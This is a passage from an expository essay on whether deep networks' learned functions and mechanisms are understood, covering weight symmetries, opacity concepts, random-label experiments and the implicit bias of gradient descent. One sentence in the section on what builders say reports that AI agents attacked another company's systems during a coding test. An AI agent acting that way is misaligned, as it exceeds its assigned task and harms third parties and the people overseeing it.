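# Do We Understand What Deep Networks Compute? Parameter Count, Training Path and the Learned Function

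## What the builders specify and what training adds

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. In deep learning, a computer sets those numbers automatically by working through examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. These networks read handwriting, predict the shapes of proteins and produce text and code. Their builders can inspect every number in a finished network and every arithmetic step it performs. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone understands what these networks compute, and part of the disagreement is about what there is to understand.

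### The formula and its parameters

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and θ (theta) is the list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. When θ is fixed, f is an ordinary function that takes an input and returns an answer. Changing θ gives a different function, although the formula stays the same.

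The formula consists of many small, similar units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, its bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max{0, z}, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any number of layers would amount to a single linear map. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

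The weights and biases together make up θ. A layer of n units that receives m numbers has n × m weights and n biases. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, draw a network with three inputs, hidden layers of four and six units, and one output. It has 16 + 30 + 7 = 53 parameters. According to Roberts and Yaida, the largest networks that year had more than 100 billion.

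### Training

The parameters start out as random draws, usually from a bell-shaped distribution. This is the initialisation, and the function it produces is useless. To improve it, the builders supply training data, pairs of an input x and the desired answer y, together with a loss, a formula for how far the network's output falls from y. A simple loss is the squared difference (f(x; θ) − y)², averaged over the training data. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

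θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, the computer takes a great many steps, each using a small random batch of the data. The builders then try the result on a test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they usually put it to use. Otherwise, they change some settings and train again.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: an architecture (the formula f, with the number and arrangement of its layers), the data, a task in the form of a loss, and a learning rule. The learning rule includes the update equation, the distribution of the starting values and settings such as the learning rate. The builders choose all four components, but not θ*, the parameter values when training stops. θ* turns the formula into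 a particular function, the learned function. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

θ* still depends on facts the builders have. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that someone with the algorithm, its settings, the data and the code has a complete representation of how the weights change. But they add that researchers can seldom predict, even roughly, how a given way of drawing the starting weights will affect the course of learning. Roberts and Yaida similarly note that the result of training, θ*, is not unique and can depend on the random start, the learning algorithm and the particular training pairs all at once.

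### Different weights, same function

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data, so many settings of θ fit it perfectly. Berner and colleagues give a theorem showing that even a network with one hidden layer, and as many hidden units as training points, can reproduce any labels on those points. The points must be distinct and the activation function must not be a polynomial. Fitting new labels to the same points requires changing only the output weights.

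A very small case shows what this freedom looks like. Suppose the training data are three points, x = −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1, and the architecture has one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output. That makes seven parameters for three labels. One setting that fits is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which equals |x|, the size of x without its sign. Call it the two-arm network, since each unit draws one arm of a V. Now swap the two hidden units, each with its own weights. The list θ has changed, and the function has not, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Or halve the weight going into one unit and double the weight coming out, so that ReLU(x) becomes 2·ReLU(x/2). Again θ is different and the output is the same for every x.

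These weight symmetries exist in every ReLU network of this layered kind. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a hidden layer of d units has d! orderings, and each unit also has its own free positive scaling factor. A layer of ten units therefore has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and rescaling makes the number of equivalent weight settings infinite. Reordering leaves the network's output unchanged whatever the activation function, but rescaling does so only for functions like the ReLU, not for smooth S-shaped ones such as tanh. The philosopher Anders Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, uses the factorial to argue that even deciding whether two networks have the same learned function can be hard.

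Reordering and rescaling are bookkeeping, though. Each unit still does the same job under another label or in other units of measurement. Compare a network with three hidden units:

2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1

This also equals |x| for every x. The last three terms add up to the straight line −x, and the first term bends that line upwards at zero. No swap or rescaling turns this bent-line network into the two-arm network. The two networks share a learned function but differ in mechanism, meaning the internal steps by which a network computes that function. Such pairs also arise without hand design. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), every architecture includes some ReLU networks whose only equivalents are reorderings and rescalings, but parameters drawn at random have a real chance of giving a network with further equivalents.

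Trained networks can also differ while solving the same task. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), gradient descent from random starts produced six distinct two-unit ReLU networks that solve XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two networks with more units than the task requires could compute exactly the same function even though the patterns of similarity among their hidden-layer activities were almost uncorrelated.

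In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much hidden activity can vary among two-layer linear networks that compute the same function. The output of such a network is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the product unchanged but changes the hidden activity from W₁x to QW₁x. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they picked a perfect solution whose hidden activities, when plotted, form the outline of an elephant. However, among perfect solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data alone determine which items have similar hidden activity. The proofs cover only linear networks, but the paper's simulations of nonlinear networks suggest the same.

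### Same data, different functions

Take the bent-line network and delete its third unit:

2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

This network has the same architecture as the two-arm network and also gives 1, 0 and 1 on the three training points. Both have a loss of exactly zero, so the training data favours neither. The two agree from x = −1 upwards. Below −1 this network's graph is flat, so at x = −3 it gives 1 while the two-arm network gives 3. A test set with all its points between −1 and 1 would not distinguish them. Such test sets are common because test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples.

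The surplus of parameter settings has two parts. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, attributes much of it to symmetries, which change the parameters without changing the outputs. The remaining settings compute different functions. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) studies networks that have a probability distribution over parameter settings rather than a single setting, and considers functions that agree on the training points but may differ elsewhere. It finds several distinct clusters of predictions, which symmetries alone cannot explain. Something other than fit to the data must determine which function a training run produces, and the obvious candidate is the run itself.

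### Four questions

"Do we understand deep networks?" combines at least four questions. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a forum essay with a mock-technical title, asks people to specify which parts they do and do not understand. Its main example is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. The program used an older method, Q-learning, which keeps a table of the score to expect from each action in each situation. The games have far too many situations for a table, so the builders replaced it with a network. That description answers one of the questions, how the learning algorithm works. Gradient descent on a known loss can be described in one line.

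Why the trained network does well on new data is a separate question. In the three-point example, if the truth is |x|, we would ask why training should end at |x| when the function that goes flat fits just as well. We can also ask which function this particular network learned, including what it outputs at −3 and at all the other inputs nobody has tried. Another question is how the network computes that function, with two arms or with a bent line.

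An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Somebody could know the learned function of the two-arm network completely and still be wrong about its mechanism, or could prove that a training method nearly always gives low test error without knowing a single output in advance. The full list of multiplications and additions is an easy answer to the mechanism question, and Roberts and Yaida grant that in this sense a trained network's workings are "entirely manifest". They find it obscure why the network computes one function and not another. People who ask for the mechanism generally want something shorter than the list, such as "it makes a straight line and bends it at zero".

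### Names for what is missing

In the philosophical literature, Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when expert humans cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it gives the output y for the input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot, upon inspection, say how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. He gives the example of a doctor who can justify a cancer diagnosis either by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that past patients with identical symptoms had cancer. Experts lack the first kind of reason when a network is inference-opaque and the second when it is training-opaque. Both definitions concern only what experts can say upon inspection, so experts might still explain an opaque network after long investigation.

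In 2022, Boge drew an earlier distinction between how-opacity, which concerns how a network learns, and what-opacity, which concerns what it learns. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets this distinction beside Søgaard's. One of Boge's cases is a network that sorted simulated particle collisions. It did almost as well from basic measurements alone as when physicists also gave it the quantities they derive from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. Apparently it had extracted equivalent information by itself. What-opacity is ignorance of what such a network has picked up from the data.

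How-opacity and training-opacity are closely related. What-opacity and inference-opacity are less closely related, because Boge thinks only deep networks have what-opacity, whereas Søgaard observes that researchers also find other kinds of learned model inference-opaque. Stein and Raidl add a broader term, learning opacity, for any failure to understand how the weights change during training, including how fast training converges and what sort of minimum it reaches.

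These terms don't correspond one to one with the four questions. Training-opacity and how-opacity go beyond the question about the algorithm, because the update rule is known but what it did with these data is not. What-opacity concerns both the learned function and its mechanism. Inference-opacity mostly concerns mechanism, although an expert might remove some of it by identifying the parts of the input that mattered. Neither pair of terms covers success on new data, since a theorem could bound the errors of a network that is opaque in all four senses.

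### The positions

Two arguments support the view that the learned function is opaque even to the builders. The argument from size, which Søgaard defends for inference-opacity, is that no human can follow so many parameters at once. The argument from the training path is that the function depends on a long, sensitive process whose outcome nobody can infer from the four things the builders chose. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible.

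Generalisation theorists answer that we can explain a network's success on new data without reading its parameters. Theorists of training dynamics, including Simon and colleagues, say that nothing in a network is hidden and that the obstacle to understanding it is complexity. They look for laws governing averages and other coarse quantities, as physicists do for gases. A third group tries to reverse-engineer the mechanism from the trained network. Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights held at zero, then cut each model down to the smallest circuit, or working part, that could still do a simple task such as closing a quotation correctly.

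## The argument that networks are too large to understand

A person can check the two-arm network by hand because it has only seven parameters, but nobody can check a network with a billion that way. People understand many large things through brief descriptions, though, so a large parameter count is only weak evidence that a network can't be understood. A more serious version of the argument claims that a trained network has no brief description.

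### Short code, long weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) set out this version of the argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in ordinary courses. After training, the network has millions of weights, and they write that they can inspect every one and still cannot say how the network classifies an image as a cat or a dog. They think that understanding requires a compact description, partly because someone who understands the code can adapt it to a new task, whereas someone who has only the weights has a system for one task.

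How short a description can be depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games. Even if we count only reasonably probable ones, with perhaps 800 moves and 100 options per move, there are 100^800 = 10^1600, and a rule that eliminated half of them would hardly help. Nobody knows how many rules unbeatable Go would take, but Lillicrap and Kording expect the rules of good play to have a heavy tail, meaning that much of what a strong player needs lies beyond the few most important rules. They mention the long and largely unsuccessful effort to distil the game into instruction books.

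Image recognition is also difficult because it depends on many separate facts about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know a good deal about each. A network that matched them would need comparable knowledge, and most of the information in its weights would have to come from the world. Short models do work where the relevant part of the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies our eyes when we turn our heads.

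The facts about balloons take up space because they are independent of one another. Perfect play in Go, by contrast, has a short description, since the rules fit on a page and a very short program could in principle find the best move by searching every continuation. But that program would never finish, and nobody has a short description that anyone could use.

Something can also be long because it contains many independent facts, and still be easy to understand. A telephone directory hardly compresses, yet anyone can explain how it works, since alphabetical order is a short rule for finding any entry. If a network stored its facts about balloons in a similarly regular way, we could understand its mechanism without knowing most of its contents. Lillicrap and Kording want a description that could do the task, and alphabetical order can't produce a phone number without the entries. Their argument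 is strong by that standard, but weaker against someone who only wants to know how the lookup works.

Lillicrap and Kording also reject a popular comparison with gases. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain. But the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, and the effects of their past soon fade. Each brain cell may be unique and shaped by events as far back as the animal's birth. In this respect, the weights of a trained network are more like brain cells than atoms. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a coarse model might still predict something useful, such as eye movements, and deny only that a handful of coarse quantities could perform the network's task. Their objection is therefore compatible with the laws of averages that Simon and colleagues look for.

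All this is conjecture, as they acknowledge. They accept that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and suggest that researchers might also look for a proof that such understanding is impossible. Understanding such a network, they say, would give programmers a language in which to write a powerful network directly, without training it.

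### The same procedure on real and random labels

The builders of a large network can also infer less from their own choices. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), which extends a 2017 paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label in a copy of the training data with a random one and trained the same architectures again with the same settings. The new labels were unrelated to the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising them.

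The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random image cropping, two common aids to generalisation. Inception and AlexNet are well-known image-recognition designs, adapted here for small images. The other two are plain layered networks.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
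| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so all four networks had learned nothing useful about new pictures, although they had learned the random labels almost perfectly. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet with 1.2 million random labels from 1,000 categories, although nobody had retuned its settings. Networks could even fit labels on images of pure noise. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

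When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Evidently the networks learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the labels that didn't fit it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs no more than 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights would be enough. The Inception network had sixteen times as many.

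The experiment targeted theories of generalisation. A measure of complexity that is the same for both training runs cannot explain why only one of them produces a network that succeeds on new pictures. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a full mathematical account was still a challenge. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, has since replied that long-standing theory can explain the result.

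The experiment supports a more modest conclusion about what a network computes. Both runs used the same architecture, learning rule and settings, yet one network recognises dogs and the other has memorised a list. Knowing only those three things would not tell us which function a given run had produced. A formula that can fit anything does not let us rule out any result in advance, but a small model does. Anyone who fits y = ax + b knows beforehand that the result will be a straight line, which cannot pass through the labels 1, 0 and 1 of the three-point example.

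But the labels differed between the runs, and the builders, who have the labels, could use them to correctly predict which network would do well on the test set. So unlike the three-point example, the experiment does not show that the same data can lead to different functions. It also gives no information about mechanism.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard considers five properties that might make deep networks opaque: they are large, they work with continuous quantities, they are nonlinear, their internal parts have no meaning assigned in advance, and they learn from small batches of data in sequence. He calls the last two instrumentality and incrementality.

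To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard takes a small model that experts consider transparent, adds that one property in the most natural way, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Taking the property away from an opaque network would be a poor test, because other causes may keep the network opaque. Similarly, if a book is hard because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

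One of his transparent models is a small decision tree that checks whether an object is red, then whether it is a cylinder, and outputs 1 or 0. The other is naive Bayes, which estimates from the training data how often each feature occurs in each class and combines those probabilities. Continuity and nonlinearity can't explain why networks are opaque, since naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and a decision tree is nonlinear. Instrumentality doesn't make a small model opaque either, since people can still read a tree that uses a compound variable such as mass, which is volume times density.

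Size does affect whether people can follow how a model reaches its answer. Suppose naive Bayes classifies a 50-word film review as positive because four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones. In a 100-word review, it might be eight against four. As reviews grow longer, more words matter than anyone can hold in mind, and often no small subset of them would give the same answer. A decision tree with a million nested conditions is impossible to follow for the same reason. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity.

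Having many parameters is not enough to make a model training-opaque. However many parameters naive Bayes has, each is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data. Training-opacity comes from training a model incrementally, when the order of the examples affects the result.

Søgaard also offers a bolder hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. He has found no counterexample in the literature, but he admits that he cannot prove that size is the only source of this opacity. The short program that plays Go by searching every continuation might be a counterexample, since nobody could follow the search that leads to a move. He could fairly answer that only the program's code is small, because running it takes an enormous number of steps.

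Søgaard's result for size needs a qualification, because a large number of parameters does not by itself make a network opaque. Replacing each hidden unit of the two-arm network with 500,000 copies of itself, and dividing every outgoing weight by 500,000, gives a network with a million hidden units and about three million parameters that still computes |x|. An expert who printed out the weights would see the same two units repeated and could explain every output in a line. Søgaard's large tree is opaque because its conditions do not repeat, and his long reviews are opaque because each word has its own weight. Both are large and lack regularity, which is very nearly what Lillicrap and Kording mean by incompressibility.

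### Pruning and distillation

Whether real networks are more like the million-unit V or the million-branch tree is partly an empirical question, and attempts to shrink them give some evidence. Pruning removes weights that the network can do without. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

Both can shrink a network a great deal. Søgaard notes that some pruning methods remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance. That would still leave 50,000 parameters in a network of a million, and 50 million in a network of a billion. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet could not in practice be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, though they cite a possible exception. They add that people cannot understand the compressed networks either. Even for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits regarded as an easy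 test, compression had not produced anything that people found readable.

Søgaard compares the problem to summarising a book. Half a page on *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full page does. Someone who wants a simple substitute g for a network f has to minimise something like

disagreement between g and f + λ × size of g

where λ sets how much brevity is worth. With a small λ, g is accurate and too long to read. With a large one, g is readable and often wrong. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected a network's answer, are near the readable end, and Søgaard cites research that found them unreliable.

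Distillation matches only outputs, so even a perfect result guarantees only that the two networks have the same learned function, not that they compute it in the same way. For example, the bent-line network has three hidden units and the two-arm network has two. Somebody could distil the first into the second, find that they agree on every input, and wrongly conclude that the original draws two arms.

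Pruning is safer in this respect because the surviving weights come from the original network. Researchers can also try to understand only part of a network. OpenAI's circuits for single tasks, such as closing a quotation, were small enough to study, although the models as a whole did much more. A small circuit for one task doesn't show that the whole model is simple enough to describe on a page.

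### Does the opacity matter for science?

Boge argues that deep networks are hard to understand because their weights don't stand for anything in advance, not because the networks are large. People can interpret a network only through its inputs and outputs. In the equation for a damped spring, by contrast, one parameter stands for the damping and another for the frequency. Computer simulations also start from someone's ideas about what they simulate. Boge therefore thinks that what-opacity, ignorance of what a network has picked up from the data, has no counterpart in simulations or other scientific models.

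Søgaard denies that the problem is unique to deep learning. Online random forests, which combine many decision trees and update them as data arrive, also have uninterpreted parts and learn incrementally, yet small ones are easy to follow. This answers Boge only in part. Søgaard asks whether an expert can trace an output through a model, but an expert who can do that might still have no idea whether the model's parts correspond to anything in the world, which is Boge's question.

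Size need not prevent an answer to Boge's question. One of his examples is a 2018 study in which Chang and colleagues used networks to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle. They adjusted the data so that a chosen quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer carried any information, and measured how far performance fell. In one version of the task, removing the mass alone left the network unable to find the particle. In another, the physicists also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. They found out what the networks relied on without interpreting the weights, but they already knew which quantities to try. A scientist whose network had found something new would not know this.

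Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, discusses a dispute over whether deep networks that people do not understand can still help them understand the world. Some philosophers think this ignorance is often harmless, and compare it to not knowing how a program computes factorials. A climate scientist can use the program without knowing its inner steps, as long as it gives the right answers. On this view, whether a network helps people understand a phenomenon depends on the evidence that connects the network to it.

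As critics have pointed out, the comparison is weak because everyone already knows what a factorial is and can define it in a line, whereas nobody has a similar definition of the function that correctly sorts pictures of handwritten digits. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels to sort. So for the network, both the inner steps and the function are unknown. A good test score is not enough to identify the function, because the network may rely on accidental correlations. One model for deciding which patients to admit to hospital predicted well overall but made harmful mistakes about some of them.

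Such a case is a problem for a scientist who wants the network to explain why something happens, but probably not for one who wants only leads for further research, since other experiments will check them. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, grant that artificial networks are hard to understand but deny that using them in neuroscience forces a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding.

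### What the builders say

The companies that build the largest networks do not claim to understand them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When such a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows precisely why it produces one word rather than another. The builders set only the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He compared the models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail.

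This is good evidence of what Anthropic's researchers could do in 2025, but weaker evidence of what is possible. Amodei was also arguing for more investment in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and his company hoped to profit from it. He did not think size made models impossible to understand. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he would "bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

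His own figures show that size is also a problem when researchers study features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. At one minute per feature, a person reading day and night would need 57 years to get through 30 million. Anthropic uses an AI system to label the features, and no person has read the whole list.

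VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team working out what its own models were doing. They quote Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote that checking models for unwanted goals was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, for example from interpretability. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI. Altman's remark is about AI's effects on the world, which could be unpredictable even if researchers knew every circuit in a model.

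Ordinary text can also be hard to analyze when there is too much of it. That July, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems while working on a coding test. Outside investigators had so much material to go through, VandeHei and Allen report, that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the people who build models "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The survey describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

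## The argument that the training path decides the function

Suppose a network has only four parameters. Anyone can read it after training, so the argument from size does not apply. Its builders may still be unable to predict from the training data which function it will compute, because many parameter settings fit those data perfectly. The setting a run ends with depends on its training path, the sequence of parameter values from the starting point to the last step.

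### A surface of perfect solutions

A network with a single output that fits n training examples exactly must satisfy n equations in its p parameters, one for each example. If p is larger than n, the equations usually leave p − n independent directions in which the parameters can move while the loss stays at zero, so the zero-loss solutions form a continuous surface.

The two-arm network from the three-point example lies on such a surface. Its left arm begins to rise at x = 0, but the arm could also begin further left, at x = −k, if it were steeper:

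ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − k)/(1 − k)

For any k with 0 ≤ k < 1, this network still outputs 1, 0 and 1 on the three training points. At x = −3, it outputs 3 when k = 0 and 5 when k = 0.5, and the output grows without limit as k approaches 1. Changing k therefore changes the learned function, unlike reordering or rescaling the hidden units.

Under a squared loss, the gradient is zero everywhere on the surface of perfect solutions, so gradient descent stops where it reaches the surface. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to arrive at some perfect solutions rather than others, although all have the same loss. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes that most perfect solutions do badly on new data, but that gradient methods seem to tend towards those that do well.

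In linear regression this bias is easy to work out. A model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ trained on the single input (1, 2) with target 2 fits perfectly whenever β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, which is a line of solutions. Each gradient step changes β by a multiple of the training input, so if β starts at zero, it can only move along the direction (1, 2). It reaches the line of solutions at (0.4, 0.8), the perfect solution closest to the start. With more weights and examples, gradient descent on a linear regression still ends at the perfect solution closest to where it began.

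### Two weights and one example

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model that expresses exactly the same functions as linear regression but has twice as many parameters. Each weight is a difference of two squares:

β₁ = u₁² − v₁² and β₂ = u₂² − v₂²

All four parameters start at the same value α. This makes both weights zero, so runs with different values of α all start from the same function, which outputs 0 for every input.

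Now train the model on the single example above, with very small steps. Let r be the error, β₁ + 2β₂ − 2, which is negative as long as the output is too low. The gradient of the squared loss is 4r·xᵢ·uᵢ for each u and −4r·xᵢ·vᵢ for each v. Every parameter therefore changes in proportion to its own size, so the u's grow exponentially and the v's shrink exponentially. Because x₂ is twice x₁, u₂ grows at twice the rate of u₁. When training ends,

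β₁ = α²(e^ν − e^(−ν)) and β₂ = α²(e^(2ν) − e^(−2ν))

where ν measures the total error over the run. The condition β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 leaves only one possible value of ν for each α. Solving for it gives the following results.

| Starting value α | β₁ | β₂ | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 2 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 2 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 2 | 0.097 |
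| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.010 |

All four runs fit the training example perfectly. On the new input (1, 0), the run from the largest start gives 0.4 and the run from the smallest gives almost 0.

Exponential growth explains the difference. With α = 10, all four squares start at 100, and small relative changes are enough to fit the data. At the end, u₁² is about 100.2 and v₁² about 99.8, while u₂² is about 100.4 and v₂² about 99.6. An exponential curve is nearly straight over such a small change, so β₁ and β₂ grow in the ratio 1 to 2, as they do in ordinary linear regression. With α = 0.01, the squares start at 0.0001, and fitting the data takes much larger relative changes. When the model fits, u₁² has grown a hundredfold, to 0.01, and u₂² has grown ten-thousandfold, to 1.

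Among all perfect solutions, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.8, compared with 1 for (0, 1). The solution (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values, 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). On this training example, a unit of β₂ adds twice as much to the output as a unit of β₁, so putting all the weight on β₂ minimizes the sum of absolute values.

For starting values in between, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if training reaches zero loss, it finds the perfect solution that minimises a function Q. They found Q by noting that if β minimises a function among the perfect solutions, the function's slopes at β must be proportional to the training input. By the equations above, arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) is proportional to xᵢ, so they took it as the slope with respect to βᵢ and integrated it to get Q. Q is nearly proportional to the sum of the squares of the βᵢ when α is large, and to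 the sum of their absolute values when α is tiny.

In this model, gradient descent goes to the perfect solution nearest to its starting parameters, as in linear regression, only at the two extremes of α. For training to get close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, α may have to be exponentially small. The relative sizes of the starting parameters also matter. If u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂, and all four are large, training leads to (1, 0.5), a third function, which gives 1 for the input (1, 0). If all four are tiny, training still leads to (0, 1).

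Knowledge of the task might show which start is better, even though the data cannot. Suppose only a few of the d inputs, say s, affect the target. From a tiny start, a number of examples proportional to s·log d is enough for the model to do well on new data, while from a large start it needs a number proportional to d. If many inputs each matter a little, this reason to start small does not apply. Tiny starting values also slow training, because the gradient is zero when all the parameters are zero and the model takes a long time to move away from that point.

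Researchers call training from large starting values the lazy regime and training from tiny ones the feature-learning or rich regime. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying the usual starting weights by different amounts. Every network fitted the training set perfectly, but test error was about 1.4% with multipliers of 2 or less and about 2.4% with multipliers of 50 or more.

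The learning rate can also matter. Vardi explains that gradient descent with steps of size η cannot settle at a minimum where the loss has a curvature above 2/η. In the two-weight model, the solution that very small steps reach from α = 10 has a maximum curvature of about 8,000, while the (0, 1) solution reached from a tiny start has 32. A learning rate of 0.01 allows at most 200, so a run at that rate could not settle at the α = 10 solution. However, different parameters can give the same function with different curvatures. Setting u₁² = 0.4, u₂² = 0.8 and both v's to zero gives the same β = (0.4, 0.8) as the α = 10 solution, but with a curvature of only about 29.

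### The maximum-margin separator

The two-weight model shows that the training path can decide the learned function. The result is still predictable, because anyone who knows α can calculate the function without training the model. Predicting the learned function is even simpler for linear classifiers.

Such a classifier computes a score w·x and assigns the label +1 or −1 according to its sign. The logistic loss on an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−y·w·x)), which keeps falling as the score moves further to the correct side but never reaches zero. The data are separable if some w classifies every training example correctly. Making that w longer always lowers the loss, so no finite w is best. The weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the classification.

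Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction tends to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training example. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y·ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every example, and the remainder grows much more slowly than log t. The result holds for every separable dataset, every starting point and every learning rate below a limit that depends on the data. One of their test cases has the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1 and the mirror images of both with label −1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), and all four points lie √2 from the boundary.

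The proof relies on the exponential shape of the loss. Once all the examples are on the correct side of the boundary, an example with a score of 5 contributes roughly 150 times as much to the gradient as an equally long one with a score of 10. Doubling the weights raises the scores to 10 and 20 and the ratio to about 22,000. Eventually the examples closest to the boundary supply almost the whole gradient, and the influence of the starting point fades as the weights grow.

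Every run of gradient descent here tends to the same classifier, ŵ, which builders can find by solving a standard optimisation problem. The training path therefore does not always make the result unpredictable. The result still depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues also trained on a similar dataset with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. After two million passes through the data, Adam had reached a classifier that made no training errors but was not the maximum-margin separator.

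Convergence is also extremely slow. The distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t, and can look negligible while the direction is still changing. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between passes 400 and 4,000, error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, although training error was already only 0.07% at pass 400.

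Real training runs are finite, so the starting weights can matter again. Vardi describes a result on linear networks in which each hidden unit connects to a single input. If training continues forever, the limit does not depend on the scale of the starting weights, but if it stops at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, large enough starting weights lead to a solution with a small sum of squares, much as in the two-weight model.

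### From linear classifiers to networks

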